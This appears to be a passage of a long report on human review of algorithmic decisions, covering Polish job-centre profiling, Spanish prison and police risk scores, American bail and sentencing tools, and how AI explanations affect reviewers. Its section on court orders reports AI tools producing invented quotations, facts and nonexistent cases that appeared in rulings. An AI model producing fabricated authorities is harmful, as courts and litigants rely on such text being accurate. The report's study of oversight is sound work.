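From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers into software, which combined them with details such as age, gender, disability and time out of work. The questions sounded open, but the counsellor had to fit each answer to a fixed list, such as the 22 permitted answers to "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" The software then displayed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or refuse. About a third of people fell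 into the third profile, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

Counsellors overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote an early field report on the system. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked time to consider the decision in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned it. The labour ministry studied counsellors' reasons for changing profiles in 2014, which suggests that counsellors had to give a reason.

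In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Because so many users disliked the tool, automation bias is a poor explanation for their near-total agreement with it.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why staff who were critical of the profiling tool so rarely overrode it. They attribute the reluctance to policy and to the way job centres were organised, including ambiguous rules, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. The ministry had no direct authority over the local job centres, but it could influence them indirectly, for example by changing the law or developing their software (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). Counsellors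 also had little basis for challenging the tool's results. Legislation said that there would be three profiles, but according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the rules for assigning people to them existed only inside the tool.

The override rate nevertheless exaggerates how far staff deferred to the computer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, describes counsellors who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, and others who treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could try a different answer from the list, and the records would then show agreement with the software. This helped some people, but it hid the tool's faults from the ministry and left the outcome to the counsellor's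 private discretion.

The system ended because of outside challenges, not overrides. The national audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use.

### Prison and police scores in Spain

The RisCanvi algorithm has estimated the risks posed by prisoners in Catalonia since 2009, including the risk that they will reoffend violently. Prison staff, such as psychologists and social workers, assess the prisoner and complete a questionnaire of up to 43 items. The algorithm then rates the risk as low, medium or high, and staff can change the rating. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that they did so in only 3.2% of cases. The rating can influence decisions on leave and parole, and a judge who reads it may believe that two independent assessments,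 the professional's and the algorithm's, agreed.

VioGén helps Spanish police decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews her and answers set questions, and the software assigns one of five risk levels. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases.

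The one-way rule is a reasonable precaution, since a woman may be killed if the danger is underestimated. But it also means the 95% may include cases where officers thought the level too high and could not lower it. In other cases, officers may have thought it too low but hesitated to raise it, because a higher level commits colleagues to more patrols and checks. Staff in both Spanish systems could keep the computed level without explaining why.

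In the Polish, Catalan and Spanish systems, the person who reviewed the result had also entered the answers, so the figures are weaker evidence than they look that almost nobody was exercising judgement. If a psychologist has already recorded that a prisoner is impulsive and hostile, a high rating partly reflects the psychologist's own opinion, which leaves less to disagree about. The Dane County judge, by contrast, received the score as an outside opinion, and American judges also depart from risk scores far more often.

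An agency can test for deference by asking staff to record their own rating after the interview but before the software displays one. Staff who then abandon their rating nearly every time it differs from the software's are deferring to the software. If the ratings seldom differ, high agreement is harmless, though the software may be adding little.

### Court orders with invented authorities

A draft judgment gives a reviewer much more to check than a score does, because any citation, quotation or statement of fact in it may be wrong. The draft may also be more persuasive than a score. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as plausible the idea that fluent, confident language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians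 showed significant automation bias when a language model's diagnostic advice was wrong.

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained such errors. They explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them in October.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of a drug company. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and the chambers released the draft before doing the usual citation check. A defence lawyer in a related case noticed the errors and wrote to the court.

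Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law, and relied on statements from people who had given no evidence. The state's lawyers pointed out the mistakes. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and the court had published an early draft that had not gone through final review.

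A citation check would have exposed most of the problems in the New Jersey opinion, but it would have missed some of those in the Mississippi order, which also contained invented facts about the case. To find those, someone had to compare the order with the court's record, which takes longer because the reviewer must know or reread the file. Courts that respond to hallucinations only by installing citation-checking software will miss this kind of error.

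Strictly speaking, neither judge rubber-stamped an AI draft, since by their own accounts the drafts went out before the review. A divorce case in Georgia is closer to rubber-stamping. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial court signed an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals suspected that the husband's lawyer had drafted the order with AI. American judges often ask the winning side to prepare an order for signature, so the judge, who did not look up the cases before signing, may well have had no idea that AI had supplied them. The appeal court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

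Somebody on the losing side, or facing the same argument elsewhere, had a reason to read each of these rulings closely and found the mistake. Many debt and eviction cases have no such reader because the defendant never responds, and courts grant defective default judgments in them even without AI. Public examples of hallucinations therefore come disproportionately from contested cases with lawyers, so they are a poor guide to how often courts sign flawed text.

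### Evidence against a general bias

Some experiments have found no special deference to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, in which participants making a decision about teachers received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

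The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It is more troubling than uniform deference because a reviewer might correct the software's mistakes about some claimants and let the same mistakes stand for others.

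The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the improvement may fade as officials forget the scandal.

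More recent work suggests that people may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, following incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0% for the public, but they were not noticeably more willing to accept correct advice.

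There is also evidence from real decisions that reviewers do not always approve what the software recommends. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studied staff at an American child-abuse hotline who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff did not catch every error, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

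### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert with the same opinion. A person who follows both uncritically would show no bias on that test. The mammography experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice at all. The second question usually matters more to an agency, because following wrong advice hurts the claimant even if the official would have deferred just as readily to a colleague.

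Repetition accounts for another part. Participants in a short survey make a few decisions with an unfamiliar tool, so they have no chance to become complacent. The radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began. An official who has approved 2,000 correct recommendations has had far more repetition than the radiologists, and the Dutch experiments could not test its effect.

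Review also depends on what the reviewer can see. Hotline staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations and with family records. Radiologists had the image, but the correct rating was a matter of judgement. A judge who receives a score with the defence lawyer present is in a position closer to the hotline worker's, while a clerk who receives only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

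Higher stakes can make people more careful or more defensive. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research showing that social accountability reduces automation bias, and notes that this is relevant to people in the public eye, such as elected judges. Accountability did not have this effect in the Polish job centres. The difference may be that a judge answers in public for the whole decision, while the counsellors feared having to answer to a supervisor for departing from the recommendation. An agency that reviews only overrides puts its staff in the same position as the Polish counsellors.

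Experience and job security make it easier to reject a wrong recommendation. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, probably because they were more confident in their own reading. A judge with secure tenure also risks less by disagreeing than a junior official does. Neither advantage prevents rubber-stamping when a senior judge signs sixty default judgments in a morning, which leaves little time to review each one.

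People reviewing AI drafts are likely to make different errors from people reviewing AI scores. They can reject a score out of general dislike for algorithms, because it is a single number that obviously came from one. A draft is harder to reject wholesale when most of it is correct and useful. Reviewers are more likely to edit the wording and keep the structure, without adding any argument or fact that the draft left out. Errors of omission are therefore a greater worry for drafts than the studies of scores suggest.

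Reviewers are most likely to rubber-stamp recommendations when the tool is usually right, they see many similar cases in a row, they have little independent information, and their manager questions them only when they disagree with the tool. Benefits offices and high-volume courts often meet all four conditions, while a contested sentencing hearing meets few.

### Signs an inspector can look for

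An inspector usually has access to the software's logs and the finished decisions, and can look for signs of rubber-stamping before interviewing anyone.

| Sign | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per case | Whether there was time to read the material at all | What the reviewer did in a longer interval, or on paper beforehand |
| Agreement rate | Which reviewers or offices almost never depart | Whether the tool was right, or whether staff changed the inputs to get the result they wanted |
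| Unedited drafts | Which rulings went out exactly as the software wrote them | Whether the reviewer checked the draft and found nothing to change |
| Identical reasons | Whether reasons refer to the person's circumstances | Whether the reviewer examined them before using standard wording |

Review time is most informative when it is extremely short. A 12-page file with 400 words a page takes about 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An experienced official may need only three or four minutes to find the passages that matter, but nobody can do that in 15 seconds. If half of an official's refusals took less than 15 seconds, the inspector has good evidence that no real examination took place, unless the official works from paper files or prepares cases in another program. Long times are much weaker evidence of careful review, since an official may leave a case open while doing something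 else. Once staff know that managers track review times, some will keep cases open longer to appear thorough.

Agreement rates are more informative when an inspector compares officials who receive similar cases. If an office assigns claims at random and nine officials depart from the software's recommendation in 4% to 8% of them, a tenth official's record of never departing from it needs an explanation. Breaking the figures down by claimants' nationality, sex or disability can also reveal selective adherence, because an official who corrects the software for one group and hardly ever for another may have an ordinary overall rate.

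Drafts and reasons also need careful interpretation. Standard wording is normal in law, and 200 people who missed the same deadline should probably receive the same explanation. The repetition is more suspicious if 200 refusals on medical grounds contain the same paragraph and none mentions the claimant's illness. A judge who makes only small wording changes on every page has read the draft but may not have checked it against the evidence.

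When several of these signs point to the same official, the inspector can pick twenty approved cases and ask which document in each file supported the result. An official who examined a file can usually find the page, even months later. The inspector should also ask a colleague whose figures look normal the same question, because some files are so poorly organised that nobody could answer it.

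## What happens when judges overrule risk scores

Judges in American criminal courts often override risk scores. In a study of 62 bail judges in one city, most made less accurate decisions than the algorithm alone would have made. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. Frequent overrides are therefore not enough to show that human review protects defendants, since a judge who wrongly rejects a recommendation to release someone does as much harm as one who follows a bad recommendation to jail them.

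### What the scores contain and how accurate they are

Most of these scores are checklists that a clerk could add up on paper. Virginia introduced a typical one statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) lists its inputs: the type of offence, any additional offences, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests or time in custody, earlier felony convictions and earlier adult imprisonment. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the threshold to select the 25% with the lowest scores. For these defendants, a probation officer or prosecutor ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet.

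The usual measure of a score's accuracy is the *AUC* (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose that two people who reoffended scored 5 and 3, and three who did not scored 4, 2 and 1. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

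Real tools do worse. The pretrial tools had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools with AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. An older analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool with a good AUC can still overstate everyone's risk. The figures are also usually based on new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes.

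Virginia's tool had an AUC of only 0.579, according to the *Online Appendix* (2023) to Stevenson and Doleac's study. Their machine-learning model, which used many more inputs, including race, reached only 0.591, so a more complex formula would hardly have helped. One reason both figures are low is that everyone who received the score had committed a similar kind of offence, which made them hard to rank by risk. A Virginia judge who ignored the score therefore gave up less information than a judge who ignored a typical bail score.

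### A simulated algorithm for New York's bail judges

The best-known evidence that judges could benefit from such tools comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mainly of failing to appear in court, at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk.

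The additional people that strict judges in New York jailed came from all levels of predicted risk. If these judges had agreed with the model about who was dangerous, they would have jailed the riskiest defendants first and then worked down the list. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, which imitated the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges, so the judges might have improved by applying their usual rules more consistently.

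In a simulation where the algorithm decided whom to release, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either could be done while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here again mostly means missing court.

These gains depend on courts following the algorithm in every case. Stevenson and Doleac point out that most early economic research made the same assumption, although in practice a person nearly always has the final say. The simulation also requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so Kleinberg and colleagues used the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges jailed would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed,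 they tried a range of assumptions.

They also had to assume that the judges had the same goal as the algorithm. This is fairly safe for bail in New York, where the law limited judges to questions of risk, and the gains remained when they allowed for judges who also cared whether a defendant had a job or a spouse. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same cases with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make only the decisions where such mistakes occurred improved the results, but letting it make all of them did so only on some views of how to weigh time in jail against missed hearings.

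### Leniency for low-risk offenders in Virginia

Judges in Virginia received recommendations based on risk scores and were free to reject them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that public safety did not detectably improve and imprisonment did not fall.

According to the 2019 version, fewer than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. The recommendation still had an effect. Defendants who scored just low enough to receive it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But defendants with high scores received longer sentences than before, which cancelled out these reductions. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

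Judges could easily decline a recommendation. Virginia requires a judge to explain in writing any sentence outside its guidelines, but the recommendation only widened the range of sentences that complied with them, so a judge who sent a low-risk offender to prison for the usual term did not have to explain why. Prosecutors share some of the responsibility, because most felony cases end in a guilty plea, often with a negotiated sentence.

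The departures differed between groups of defendants. The *Online Appendix* compares defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The results, converted from a logarithmic scale, show sentences about 23% shorter for young defendants, 12% shorter for women and 12% longer for Black defendants. Sentences were also about 7% shorter for married defendants and for unemployed defendants.

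Judges were probably lenient towards young defendants on purpose. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less blameworthy. The tool increased young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been about 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. These overrides count as mistakes if decisions are judged only by predicted risk, but a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the defendant deserves a second chance.

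No such principle justifies treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool influenced judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

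A second Virginia study's findings were more favourable to the tool. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. The tool's recommendations raised low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average and narrowed the sentencing gap between men and women. But judges rejected recommended alternatives to incarceration more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average.

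Ho also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative and the judge agreed, about 14% of offenders reoffended. When the judge chose incarceration instead, 25.71% did. The comparison does not support the conclusion, because judges may have incarcerated the people who worried them most. For example, a judge might jail only one of two low-scoring offenders because that one had just gone back to using heroin. A higher reoffending rate among those jailed would then reflect the judge's skill in identifying who was riskier. The other possible explanation is that jail itself makes people reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

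Both studies found that recommendations changed sentences, that judges often rejected them, and that Black defendants benefited less from them than other defendants at the same level of risk. The studies reach different conclusions about whether the state as a whole was better off. Stevenson and Doleac's conclusion is more convincing because they compared eligible with ineligible cases before and after the tool was introduced. Their comparison therefore included both the longer sentences for high scorers and the shorter ones for low scorers.

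### Recommendations that protect the judge

A recommendation can also change what a judge risks by being lenient. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that mistakes then have less serious consequences for the judge. If a judge releases a man who then robs a shop, the judge can point out that the tool recommended release.

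Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked in the same way. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300% for defendants with higher scores, yet sentences fell on average after the tool was introduced. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for a shorter sentence, although they did not test this directly.

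*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites earlier research by Albright which found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. The pattern in Virginia was similar, although the two states used different tools at different stages of a criminal case. In both states, judges decided which defendants received the leniency that the tool recommended.

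Elections make judges more cautious for a while. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, and went back to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the judges' decisions were no more effective in the weeks when they agreed with the tool more often.

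### Which overrides help

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city on the American east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended release in about 84% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

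Some of these overrides only reflect a judge's general leniency. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

Here *M* is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them, or 16%, miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 800 with the lowest scores and 108 of them, or 13.5%, had done so, Δ would be 2.5 percentage points. A positive Δ means that the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have if it had released the same number. As in New York, the calculation relies on lenient judges' cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

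On average, Δ was 2.4 percentage points, an increase in misconduct of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among defendants the judges released and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants, including those in jail. Releasing everybody would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, but not the number of incidents, because more people would have been free to commit them.

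The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify this group exactly, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. Compared with the algorithm, the first group increased misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the rest reduced it by 1.5.

The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, and they gave similar weight to age and criminal record. Years of experience made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers less likely to be in the stronger group.

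| Information or decision | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number, or an address outside the state | Much less likely to release, although neither was a good predictor of misconduct | Gave these facts less weight |
| Warning signs in the report, such as a threat to a victim | More likely to release despite them, although they did predict misconduct | Took them more seriously |
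| Cash bail | 9.9 points more likely to require it | Relied more on supervision, drug or alcohol conditions and no-contact orders |
| A serious violent arrest of someone else on pretrial release | Release rates fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts | No measurable change |

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on cash bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. About a third of all the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group.

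These judges had little opportunity to learn anything new at the hearing. They generally made up their minds beforehand from a written report, then announced the decision by video link in less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the defence lawyer added little. The judge in Dane County, who heard from both sides, tended to do better than the tool there. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence against letting judges overrule a locally tested score using the same written report, but weaker evidence about judges who hold a proper hearing.

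A study of magistrates in Harris County, Texas, suggests when judges have good reason to depart from a formula. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 22,361 bail decisions with small decision trees, short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. Most decisions fitted such rules, but between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions fitted none of the good models. The researchers read the records for a sample of these exceptions. Every sampled decision involved a mistake in the data or forms, charges in another county that were missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the data did not include. Overrides on grounds like these add information that the formula lacks, while giving the current charge extra weight usually does not.

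When the magistrates decided similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. When judges are this inconsistent, letting them freely override a score makes a defendant's chance of release depend heavily on which judge is on duty.

### Judges who ignore the score

Pennsylvania introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2020 after ten years of work. Pruss interviewed 15 judges and eight other people involved with the criminal courts, and found that the judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and even those who strongly supported risk assessment in general criticised this one. The state sentencing commission's analysis found that the tool had made no difference to sentences.

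Pruss blames how the state introduced the tool more than distrust of algorithms. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the most controversial parts, including a display comparing the defendant's risk with other people's. This left a small box that read "Additional Information" if the risk was low or high. The box was meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, but counties' practices for ordering these reports varied widely. The commission also had trouble getting information about the tool to judges. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part in the study, and they probably knew more about the tool than most.

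Judges in Virginia sometimes had no suitable alternative to jail. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report* reports that most judges in the state thought risk assessment should play a role but did not defer to it fully. Judges stressed that the tool was useful only where acceptable alternatives to jail existed. If the nearest drug treatment programme has a six-month waiting list, a judge may send an offender to jail even after agreeing that he is low-risk.

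Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools and think the decline in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

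That is a fair reading of the American evidence on risk scores, but it does not apply to reviewers such as the Polish counsellors and the Catalan prison staff, who almost never overruled their tools. An average can also hide mistakes in both directions. If a judge detains one defendant by following a wrong high score and releases another by rejecting a correct high score, the court's overall detention rate is the same as if both decisions had been right.

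### What carries over to language models

Almost all of this research concerns American courts and simple scores, so the override rates are weak evidence of how judges will treat a recommendation from a language model. A judge can ignore a score without adding to the few minutes the decision takes, but a judge who ignores a competent draft may have to spend the afternoon writing a new one. Virginia's judges used their tool less over time, but judges could easily use a tool more over time if it saves them work.

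The stronger judges beat the algorithm by using facts in the written report that the formula left out, such as a threat to a victim. A language model can read that report too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such models could in theory use unstructured material such as clinical reports to predict behaviour, though this would raise new questions about whether the predictions are valid. If a model used such facts well, fewer judges would have an advantage over it. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's checklist with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. But a language model that reads the whole report may be misled by the same things as the weaker judges, such as an address in another state. Judges would still be needed to notice when a report describes the wrong person and to hear information that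 nobody wrote down.

The racial pattern is the finding most likely to carry over to language models, because it came from the judges' discretion and had little to do with how the score was calculated. If a language model recommended probation for two similar offenders, a judge would be just as free to accept the recommendation for one and reject it for the other. The model could also give judges a more persuasive excuse for leniency than a ticked box, since it can write a page of reasons for them to adopt. Judges' decisions in Kentucky give reason to doubt that they would use those reasons equally for Black and white defendants.

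For recommendations on questions of law, which have no later outcome to check, nobody could repeat the comparison that exposed the weaker bail judges.

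## Designing a review that catches errors

A reviewer can often check the basis of a legal recommendation even when no later outcome can show whether the recommendation was right. For example, if a draft ruling relies on a payment record, the reviewer can open the record. Whether reviewers do this and notice mistakes depends partly on four design choices: what the AI shows, when it shows it, how the decision is divided into parts that a person can check, and which cases get closer review.

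### What the AI shows

A tool that shows only a verdict, such as "refuse", gives the reviewer nothing to check. In most early experiments, adding an explanation helped people notice faulty reasoning less than designers had hoped.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence 89%. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further.

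On the beer reviews and the law school questions, the explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For the law school questions, the explanations of correct answers came from a test-preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer from the AI on these questions had therefore read a competent argument for it, much like a judge who receives a fluent draft of a mistaken ruling.

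*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Its main example is deciding whether a maze has a way through. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people only the AI's answer and confidence worked as well. They classified the explanations after the results were public, so new experiments need to confirm the pattern.

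Four of the 24 concerned reoffending or pretrial detention. The explanations showed how much each factor, such as age, contributed to the prediction. A reviewer can use such a list to spot a wrong input, but not to determine whether the defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

Where verification is possible, it can make even a poor tool useful. Suppose a person can always tell when the AI is right, accepts those answers and works out the rest alone. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, their joint accuracy is

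*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they reach 82%. The formula assumes the person does as well on cases the AI gets wrong as on any others. This is optimistic, because difficult cases are often difficult for both.

An AI tool's explanation may let a reviewer verify one answer but not its opposite. If the tool finds a notice clause in a contract, it can quote the clause for the judge to check. If it finds no such clause, it has nothing to quote, so the judge has to search the contract, or at least see which pages the tool searched.

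Accurate quotations can mislead if they all support one side. In a pilot, Bansal and colleagues found that wrong advice influenced people less when the AI highlighted evidence for the two most likely answers instead of one, although overall accuracy did not improve. A court's research tool could show the best authorities for each party without making a recommendation.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites two more recent experiments that support showing evidence. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that free-form explanations from language models increased reliance on wrong answers, and that sources could reduce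 it. Highlights and sources both direct readers to the original document, which they can skip if they have a summary.

### Warnings that the AI may be biased

A tool could also warn reviewers about its own bias. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in a parole experiment, reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from Florida criminal records. The researchers copied each criminal history across race and sex groups, so every group had the same rate of reoffending.

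Participants decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. There was no real AI. Half the recommendations were right, and a random number generator produced the bias figures.

The main reported result, that the chart made decisions fairer, may reflect the number of cases participants decided in each condition. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when they worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. But participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The 8 cases included only four candidates of each race, so a single mistake changed the accuracy for one race by 25 points. By chance alone, an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap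 of about 27 points over 8 cases, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32.

The reported gaps are no larger than that. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the difference in the number of cases would not significantly affect the results, but this calculation suggests that this difference could account for the whole improvement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

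Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with 59% of the recommendations without the chart and 57% with it, which was not a significant difference. The chart also made the tool harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

A judge who receives an accurate warning that a tool is too harsh on Black defendants still does not know whether the tool is wrong about a particular defendant, or how much to adjust for the bias. The court can make better use of the warning by fixing or withdrawing the tool.

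### When the AI shows it

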